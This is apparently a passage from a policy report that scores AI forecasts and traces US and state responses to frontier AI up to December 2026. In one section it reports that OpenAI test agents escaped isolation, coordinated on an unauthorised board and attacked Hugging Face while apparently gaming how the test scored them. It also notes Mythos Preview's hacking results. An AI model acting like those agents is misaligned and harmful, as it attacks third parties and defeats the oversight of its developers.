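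Amodei may also have misjudged which danger would come first. In 2023 he listed cybersecurity, nuclear technology and chemistry as concerns but singled out biology. By his own account, the clearest demonstration of real risk by 2026 had come in cybersecurity.

### Forecasts about work

In March 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026.

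He did not make clear whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was wrong by a wide margin. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, so even at a leading AI company the share would have had to more than triple in under a year. The forecast was much closer if it referred only to Anthropic's code. In a June 2026 article, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Despite that increase, the share was still below 90% eight months after the deadline.

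The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. A programmer may spend the morning deciding what a program should do, have a model write it in a minute, and spend the afternoon checking it. In that case, AI has written all the code but done perhaps half the job, or less.

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In his January 2026 essay he repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs and agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. Early signs of weaker demand for young workers in a few occupations fall far short of what he predicted, but the forecast runs until May 2030, more than three years away.

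### What outsiders expected

Forecasters outside the AI companies have often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on other questions) predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In a later FRI panel, the median forecast for a coding benchmark was 14%, and AI achieved 33%. FRI concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

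Forecasts for the biology trial erred in the opposite direction. Before it finished, a group of subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the participants with AI would complete the core tasks, against 12% of those without. Both figures were too high, and the success rate with AI was not double the rate without it. Forecasters can evidently underestimate how well a model will do on a test and still overestimate what a beginner can do with it in a laboratory.

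Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, have moved both earlier and later. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* describes how users' average estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years, which put the date near 2030. By July 2026, the forecast date had moved later, to October 2032. The date for an easier milestone, "weakly general AI", had also moved later, to August 2028. These changes show that forecasters were unsure, but it is too early to tell which estimates were more accurate because neither date has arrived.

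Some outsiders expected faster AI progress than most developers did. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. They later estimated actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, then at about 75%. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would take a little over three years at 65% of that pace, or two years and eight months at 75%.

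Forethought points out that the scenario was meant to illustrate an early arrival, although many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is now 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it arrives after 2050. The gap between 75% and 100% is therefore smaller than his stated uncertainty.

### The forecasts side by side

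Outcomes are as of October 2026.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Feb 2019 | People could use language models for fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam | None | Little sign of it in 2019; true of spam by 2025; limited visible effect from influence campaigns |
| Altman, Mar 2021 | Programs will read legal documents and give medical advice | Mar 2026 | Met, as a statement about ability |
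| FRI tournament, 2022 | AI wins Olympiad gold in 2030 (experts) or 2035 (superforecasters) | 2030 or 2035 | Reached in July 2025; forecasts 5 and 10 years too late |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Substantial risk that AI without guardrails supplies every missing step of a biological attack | July 2025 to July 2026 | Unproven; novices gained little in the mid-2025 trial |
| Amodei, Jan 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026–2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
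| Amodei, Mar 2025 | AI writes 90% of code, then perhaps essentially all | Sept 2025, then Mar 2026 | Missed; over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, Apr 2025 | Month-by-month progress in *AI 2027* | Various | About 65%, later 75%, of the predicted pace |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go; unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open; not visible yet |
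| Experts and superforecasters on the biology trial, 2025 | 27% succeed with AI, 12% without | Aug 2025 | Too high; 5.2% and 6.6% |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | General AI in about 2030 | About 2030 | Open; date since moved to Oct 2032 |

### Ability and effect

Developers and people who had recently worked with them predicted progress in model capabilities roughly correctly or somewhat too fast, while most outsiders predicted it too slow. No forecast in the table about the resulting effects on the world has clearly come true on time. The share of code written by AI is partly a measure of capability and partly an effect, because it also depends on how programmers choose to work. Amodei's forecast of that share was wrong too, though by less than outsiders' forecasts about the Olympiad.

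Amodei's view of his own record is consistent with this. In early 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he might not have predicted the specific direction that code took. The dated evidence mostly supports this claim about models. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast also fits this pattern, since Narayanan and Kapoor judged it accurate about technology and mostly wrong about society.

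This is probably because a forecast of social effect depends on more steps. For AI to remove half of entry-level office jobs by 2030, models have to become good enough, employers have to reorganise around them, and the affected people must not find similar work elsewhere. Suppose a forecaster gives each step a 70% chance of happening in time if the earlier ones do. The chance of all three is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the forecast is more likely to be wrong than right even though each step is likely.

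AI researchers expect a delay between machines outperforming people at every task and the full automation of labour. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median dates for the two were 2047 and 2116. The survey's phrasing explains some of that 69-year gap, but Sarma and colleagues report that wording typically moves such estimates by only ten to fifteen years.

The sample is small, and it makes forecasts of AI abilities look better by comparison because their outcomes are easier to check. It is easy to check whether a model has won a medal, but hard to tell, even afterwards, whether AI caused a rise in unemployment. Forecasts of social effects therefore stay open for longer and can look less accurate than they are. Some do come true, such as the part of the GPT-2 warning about spam, which came true after most people had stopped watching for it.

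### What the difference means for a lawmaker

In his testimony, Amodei urged senators to write policy for where the technology would be in two to three years. The record supports that advice when a law depends on what models can do. A senator who had planned around the superforecasters' date for the Olympiad would have been ten years late. The advice is riskier when a law depends on a social effect arriving on schedule. If Congress had responded to the forecast about code by paying to retrain programmers in September 2025, it would have had to guess whether any of them would lose work, and which ones.

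Testing new models for dangerous abilities is useful as soon as models improve, even if nobody misuses them for years, but a large programme for displaced workers is useful only once workers are displaced, and it may help the wrong people if the forecast is wrong about which occupations are affected. Sarma and colleagues recommend roughly this split, with safety and security measures based on developments in capability and workforce policy adjusted to observed effects such as lost jobs. The drawback of waiting for such effects is that some people will already have lost their jobs.

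A lawmaker should also ask for a range of dates. *Broad Timelines* calculates from Kokotajlo's forecast that transformative AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% after that. An official who heard only "2030" would prepare for the next term and might neglect the 28% chance that it comes sooner. Forethought also worries that if a well-known year passes without transformative AI, people will dismiss everyone who mentioned it. Governments could then ignore a correct warning because an earlier one named the wrong year.

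### Why the scores are uncertain

Amodei made four of the ten forecasts in the table, because he runs a leading company and makes more dated predictions than most of his rivals. His errors are not independent, so if his dates tend to be a year or two too early, that is evidence about him and much weaker evidence about developers in general. Executives who predicted nothing specific have no misses to count. Neither do the academics who called GPT-2 nothing special, since they named no future event that could prove them wrong, although later models make their judgement look poor.

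Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to score. Forecasters are often graded with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability they gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Amodei put no number on "a substantial risk" in 2023, so he could reasonably claim to have meant 20% or 60%. If the danger did not materialise, a 20% forecast would score 0.04, which is very good, while a 60% forecast would score 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have earned by saying 50% to everything.

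Several of the outcomes were also reported by people with a stake in them. Anthropic counts its own code, OpenAI looks for misuse of its own models, and the team behind *AI 2027* graded its own scenario, though it gave itself an unflattering mark. The biology trial is more independent, with results assessed blind and a main outcome registered in advance, but one of its two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body.

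Finally, a warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts. OpenAI held back GPT-2 and then saw little misuse, which could mean that the caution worked or that it was unnecessary. In 2019 it seems more likely to have been unnecessary, because OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce its results, and larger language models were already public before the full GPT-2 came out. Forecasts about biology are harder to judge. Anthropic has run classifiers against weapons-related answers since mid-2025, so the absence of an AI-assisted biological attack is weak evidence of what would have happened without them. Amodei's forecast was explicitly about AI without guardrails, and the trial by Hong and colleagues is informative partly because they switched the classifiers off.

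## Why was it hard to persuade governments, and what moved them?

Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models by 4 December 2026, more than three years after Amodei's Senate testimony. Lawmakers had heard the warnings in hearings, private meetings and interviews, but they had reasons to discount them, some better than others. Forecasts seldom moved them to act.

### Growth that people cannot picture

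People badly underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants an invented pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to estimate by intuition what it would be five years later. The index was growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the right answer was about 22,000. They reported that in experiments of this kind it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did daily experience with growth processes.

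Lammers, Crusius and Gast found the same bias in how people judged a real epidemic in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020). Americans surveyed in late March 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading fast, perceived the growth in cases as roughly linear. In two further studies, participants who were told to avoid this mistake saw the growth more accurately and were more willing to support social distancing. So the bias can affect which policies people support, and explaining it sometimes reduces it.

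The same mistake about AI would lead to a large underestimate. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon grows about sevenfold in one year and about 330-fold in three. Someone who expected the first year's gain to repeat in each of the next two would predict a 19-fold increase, less than 6% of the 330-fold increase.

In September 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of policy, called exponential change, which he said was almost without precedent, "the hardest concept to communicate" (Axios, *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*). He and Amodei were about to visit congressional leaders and committee heads, and planned to tell them that Anthropic's annual revenue of $5 billion was "small potatoes" beside what it would be in a year. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that the annualised figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

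But growth bias cannot be the whole explanation. Wagenaar and Sagaria's numbers followed an exact rule, whereas a lawmaker looking at AI had to judge whether the trend would last. Superforecasters can do the arithmetic, yet their forecasts for when AI would win an Olympiad gold medal were still ten years too late. Many people probably understood the trend but did not believe it would continue.

### Warnings from the people who sell the product

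Large claims about AI can also attract investors, so a senator cannot tell from a company's forecast alone whether the company believes it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A warning is more credible if the speaker gives something up to act on it, as when a company delays a product it could have sold.

Altman's testimony shows why senators might have been wary. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but a senator who had based a licensing bill on his advice would have lost the support of her best-known witness.

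Companies could also make large proposals at little risk. OpenAI published an industrial policy paper that compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and suggested tax reform and a four-day working week. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* concluded that companies could propose such policies knowing they were unlikely to be adopted, "and still claim they warned Washington."

By 2026, money from the AI industry was also funding both sides of the debate over regulation. Public First, a political funding group backed in part by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favoured stricter rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, which wanted light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,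 according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. A legislator who heard an alarming forecast from one AI company could therefore find people at another paying to prevent the rules the first company wanted.

### What legislators respond to

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs and a longtime political operative, told Axios that politicians say they lead but typically follow voters, and that they move very quickly once they see how voters feel about an issue. Experimental evidence partly supports him. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal, then gave a randomly chosen half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Members who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wished.

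Public concern about AI was not enough to make Congress act. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was still 50% in 2025. Yet Congress passed nothing on frontier models between 2023 and 2025. Few voters chose candidates on this issue, so members of Congress lost little by leaving it alone.

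Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US policymakers before and after ChatGPT's release for *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI*. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, but a majority favoured government oversight, and support among Republicans rose markedly between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT, which officials could try for themselves, seems to have changed some minds, although local officials do not write federal law.

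State legislators also engaged with messages built on a story at least as much as with messages built on expert information. Schiff and Schiff (2023) report this in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, for which they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 legislators about AI policy. They measured engagement by actions such as following a link, which doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a bill.

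In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews in and around the federal government to explain when governments act. He described three streams that run mostly independently. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a change in the problem or in politics lets an advocate join all three, and it usually closes soon. Advocates therefore keep proposals ready and look for problems to attach them to.

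In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are one kind of event that opens a policy window. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, to a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn of it at about the same time, so officials have little chance to prepare a reassuring account. Birkland found that focusing events have less effect where no organised group is ready to use them.

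The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a standard example. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. Forecasts about transformative AI meet almost none of Birkland's conditions, since they appear gradually, in essays and charts, without identifiable victims.

### The sceptical lawmaker's case

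A lawmaker could understand exponential growth, suspect nobody's motives and still decline to act, because people making similar forecasts had often been wrong. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". In 2019 Elon Musk said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Serious engineers worked on both technologies, but neither prediction came true. A legislature that rewrote the law for every such promise would spend much of its time on industries that never appeared, and each mistake would leave behind an agency, paperwork and some companies that profit from them. Lawmakers also answered to voters who had more immediate problems.

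A policymaker who believes that AI will matter as much as the Industrial Revolution still has to decide what to do. She could license developers, subsidise them, make them pay for harms, restrict chip exports, or stay out of the way so that her country develops the technology first. People can argue for any of these policies on the grounds that AI is important, even though some of the policies contradict each other. The warning would help her choose only if it predicted an outcome that depends on which policy she chooses. Clark's forecast about revenue was accurate, but it doesn't help her because it was compatible with any AI law or none.

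The people asking for action could not fill the gap, since even Anthropic did not yet know how best to test for the risks. As late as November 2026, Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, doubted that anyone knew how to audit frontier models. In CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, she asked what training auditors would have and how they would stay independent, and worried that an audit would serve as a "security blanket". Her members would rather avoid costly rules, but her questions still need answers.

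This was a strong case against detailed safety rules in 2019, and still a respectable one in 2023. It is a weaker case against spending a little money to find out more. In his 2023 forecast about biological weapons, Amodei specified a danger and a period, and a government could have paid for laboratory trials without believing him. A sceptic who cannot tell which rule is right has a reason to want such trials.

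### From the Senate hearing to Paris

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let politicians try AI for themselves. At the Senate hearing in May 2023 where Altman proposed licensing, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written, read in a software-generated copy of his voice. Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing system that September, but Congress did not adopt it. President Biden acted without Congress in October, issuing an executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

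In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that said the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration was not binding. Its most lasting result was new institutions. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the United States announced one of its own.

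The EU went further and bound developers by law. Its original proposal for an AI Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some after ChatGPT appeared, and the act took effect as law in 2024. This shows that a legislature can bind frontier developers without waiting for a disaster, though it was much easier for the EU because a bill was already moving through Parliament.

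By the Paris AI summit in February 2025, competition was the main subject. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that was close to the best American ones and reportedly cost much less. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. His vice-president, J.D. Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, and within days Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

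The evidence of risk had not weakened by the time of the Paris summit. The first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, had come out less than two weeks earlier. Models had improved a great deal since Bletchley, yet governments had become less interested in restraining them. If evidence persuades governments, this change needs an explanation. The most likely one is that governments had also seen DeepSeek and drew a different lesson from it about what to fear.

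American legislators did act on harms they could see. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The victims were identifiable, many were teenagers, and hardly anybody opposed the bill. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a pending bill. After California's governor vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, several states passed less strict laws that require frontier developers to be more transparent.

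### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Companies' claims about the power of their own products are usually open to doubt, but this time a government could check them.

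The UK AI Security Institute, founded at the time of Bletchley, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges that no model could complete a year earlier. The institute also set it a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the tests do not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

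Amodei called the broader lesson "beyond doubt", which overstates these results, but officials did respond. The US Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to discuss the threat. The White House changed its position more. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that the White House's legislative framework in March had asked Congress to protect children, restrain electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI. By June Trump had signed an executive order that Amodei welcomed as an incremental step towards a greater role for government, and the administration had issued an export-control order against Anthropic's models. In December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the administration's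 approach as, in effect, approval before release. The administration had dismissed safety as a subject in Paris, but it had now adopted something close to what Altman proposed in 2023. Because it did so without a statute, a later president could drop the approach just as easily.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them.

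This was close to what Birkland calls a focusing event. It was sudden, it had a named victim, and most officials learned of it when the public did. Loss of control had previously been a subject of essays and laboratory demonstrations, but now it had happened to a company on a particular weekend. But the damage was small compared with that of an oil spill, and few voters had ever used Hugging Face.

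On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Yet it might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

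Two days is very little time to design a regulatory system, so the sponsors probably already had the idea or much of the text, as Kingdon would expect. They used the attack as an occasion to introduce the proposal, though it did not quite fit the attack. The bill was still in committee in late November.

### The White House accord

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that by September the heads of some AI companies were themselves asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord instead. The companies promised internal teams to monitor their models, external auditors, and a committee of directors to review both.

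The accord is voluntary, so Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself, gave up little of his earlier position by signing it. He did accept that the companies should not be the only ones checking frontier models. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the White House's work on AI, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

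On 3 December the task force and the signatories agreed on deadlines. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the later date. No law penalises a company that misses these deadlines, but a miss would at least be public, which makes the accord easier to check than most earlier promises.

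### The November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Clark had predicted a year earlier that AI would be a huge issue in these elections. He expected the argument to be about jobs, but much of it was about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

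Residents complained about higher electricity bills, water use and noise from data centres. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. Ballots in ten states included forty-one local measures to restrict them, and Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that voters sided against the industry in all but one. The measures included bans, temporary moratoriums and limits on energy use, though some were only advisory. Few national responses to AI that year had as much legal force.

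Politicians changed position quickly. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres, but he still lost. David Crowley, a Democrat who became governor-elect of Wisconsin, first opposed a moratorium, then supported one after his Republican opponent attacked him over it. After the vote, Hawley became the most senior Republican to back a national moratorium, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*.

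The effect of data centres on the result is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. But it is easy for voters to say that an issue mattered when an interviewer names it, and they ranked the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy higher among their concerns. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a *Newsweek* analysis in which the strongest supporters of faster data-centre construction were the most likely to lose their seats. But many of those supporters were presumably Republicans, who did badly almost everywhere that day, so some would have lost whatever they thought about data centres.

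The election results of the two AI funding groups do not settle the question either. Public First backed 17 candidates for Congress and 10 won, while Leading the Future backed 48 and 41 won. NDTV Profit notes that Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, which would raise its success rate whatever voters thought about AI.

### Was it evidence or hostility?

In his June essay, Amodei wrote that evidence had made AI's power and risks "undeniable". Another explanation is that politicians acted because voters were angry about jobs, data centres and the conduct of technology companies. We would expect evidence to have prompted action soon after the test results changed, against the dangers the tests revealed, and voter anger to have prompted action as elections approached, against the things voters disliked.

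The spring of 2026 fits the first account. The administration began to take a role in releasing models within about two months of the Mythos Preview results, and its concern was computer security, which was not a popular cause. Officials could also act on technical findings without waiting for a vote in Congress. The autumn fits the second account much better, because voters and candidates focused on buildings, water and electricity bills, and these concerns did not depend on what a model could do in a test.

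A poll taken between these two periods shows that people were worried about more than data centres. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, after the Hugging Face attack and just before the accord. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

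People can call a goal important without giving anything up for it, so the poll overstates what they would sacrifice. But respondents did distinguish between goals. Only about half gave promoting innovation the same importance, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, Trump's main argument against slowing down. Two-thirds disapproved of his handling of AI, but this was of limited benefit to Democrats, since 39% of respondents trusted neither party on the subject. A single poll cannot show whether the Hugging Face attack had raised concern about control or whether people had felt it for years.

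Amodei regards hostility to data centres as largely a symbol of, or outlet for, wider economic anxieties about AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent a fear of being replaced and losing one's livelihood, along with rising energy prices. Both men would benefit if opposition to data centres became support for their own policies. In Texas, Clayton Tucker won the race for agriculture commissioner after promising to fight data centres, and he said ranchers everywhere worried about their water. It is simpler to assume that the ranchers' concern really is water. When 76% of voters told NBC that they would oppose a new data centre in their own community, some surely had AI in mind, but people would also oppose a noisy building that raised their bills if it had nothing to do with AI.

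Governments took some of their fastest binding action of the year in response to company conduct. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped send restricted chips to China. In November the Commerce Department closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Lau and colleagues describe new bipartisan support for tighter export controls. New findings about what AI models can do did not prompt any of this, though the argument for controlling chips assumes that the models matter.

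Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits of frontier developers, was more optimistic about a federal law in December 2026 than a year earlier. She told the Associated Press this was because the public had become more engaged and states were passing laws. She did not mention test results, which suggests that they had less influence on the legislators she works with.

### Federal legislation in December 2026

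Public anger seems to have given legislators in Congress a reason to want a bill, and the events of the spring and summer gave them much of what to put in it. The first to move after the election was a bipartisan electricity bill that would, among other things, have the federal energy regulator protect customers from data-centre costs. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it still needed amendments and a final vote. The frontier-model bills were further behind. Their provisions on testing, shutdown and AI that helps to build better AI come from the technical debate, and the local ballot measures addressed none of these subjects.

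| Bill | Position on 4 December 2026 | Who would check models | Government's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | In a House committee | No testing system | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Revised; its original Republican co-author has not signed on | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
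| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | New Senate bill | Independent organisations | Refuse a licence, which every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government staff inside companies | Set safety standards and block release |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how quickly a company's models improve and require human oversight of that company's research. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. None of the three bills that set up testing would override stronger state laws, although the first version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas.

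Legislators had not agreed on what a final law should contain, or on whether it should replace state laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the new Democratic majorities need at least four Republican senators to pass a law. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including roughly 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Even after the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the power to order an emergency halt would start almost at once. If Congress moved as fast after the Hugging Face disclosure as it did after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, it would pass the act in December 2027, and most of its measures would begin in June 2029.

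## How much evidence should a government require before it acts?

California faced this question before Congress did, when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on frontier AI developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom and the bill's critics in Congress said that it was not based on evidence. Researchers then argued for most of a year about what that objection meant.

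### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, publish a version of it and follow it. It would also have required them to test each model for the ability to cause a "critical harm", such as a biological attack that killed many people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have had to be able to switch off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). An outside auditor would have checked each developer every year, and a new state board would have overseen the system.

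The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of these duties as having a policy, publishing it and keeping to it. Two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and two other professors called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it did not require a licence (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024).

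### The objection from Congress and the veto

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 7 August. She said there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also said that nobody had yet developed standard tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm, so developers could not know whether they were complying.

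A week later Lofgren and seven other Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that it had "very little public safety benefit". In a letter to the speaker of the state assembly, however, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) supported its protection for whistleblowers and praised its public reporting requirements because they would make frontier models and "their true risks" more transparent. They preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical tools an attacker would need.

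The lack of standard tests was a good argument against penalties that depended on them. Objecting that there had been no casualties was less convincing, because the bill was meant to prevent the first ones.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he said that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and rejected a solution not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He did not say what such an analysis would have to show. He also objected that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, but he cited no evidence for this forecast.

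Wiener replied, according to his office, that companies had made admirable voluntary commitments but nobody could enforce them. Newsom asked three academics to help write better rules. One of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI company that had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) reported.

### The case for a high standard

Five days before the veto, Li and sixteen other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence of risk. They warned that significant legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers did not clearly understand the risks.

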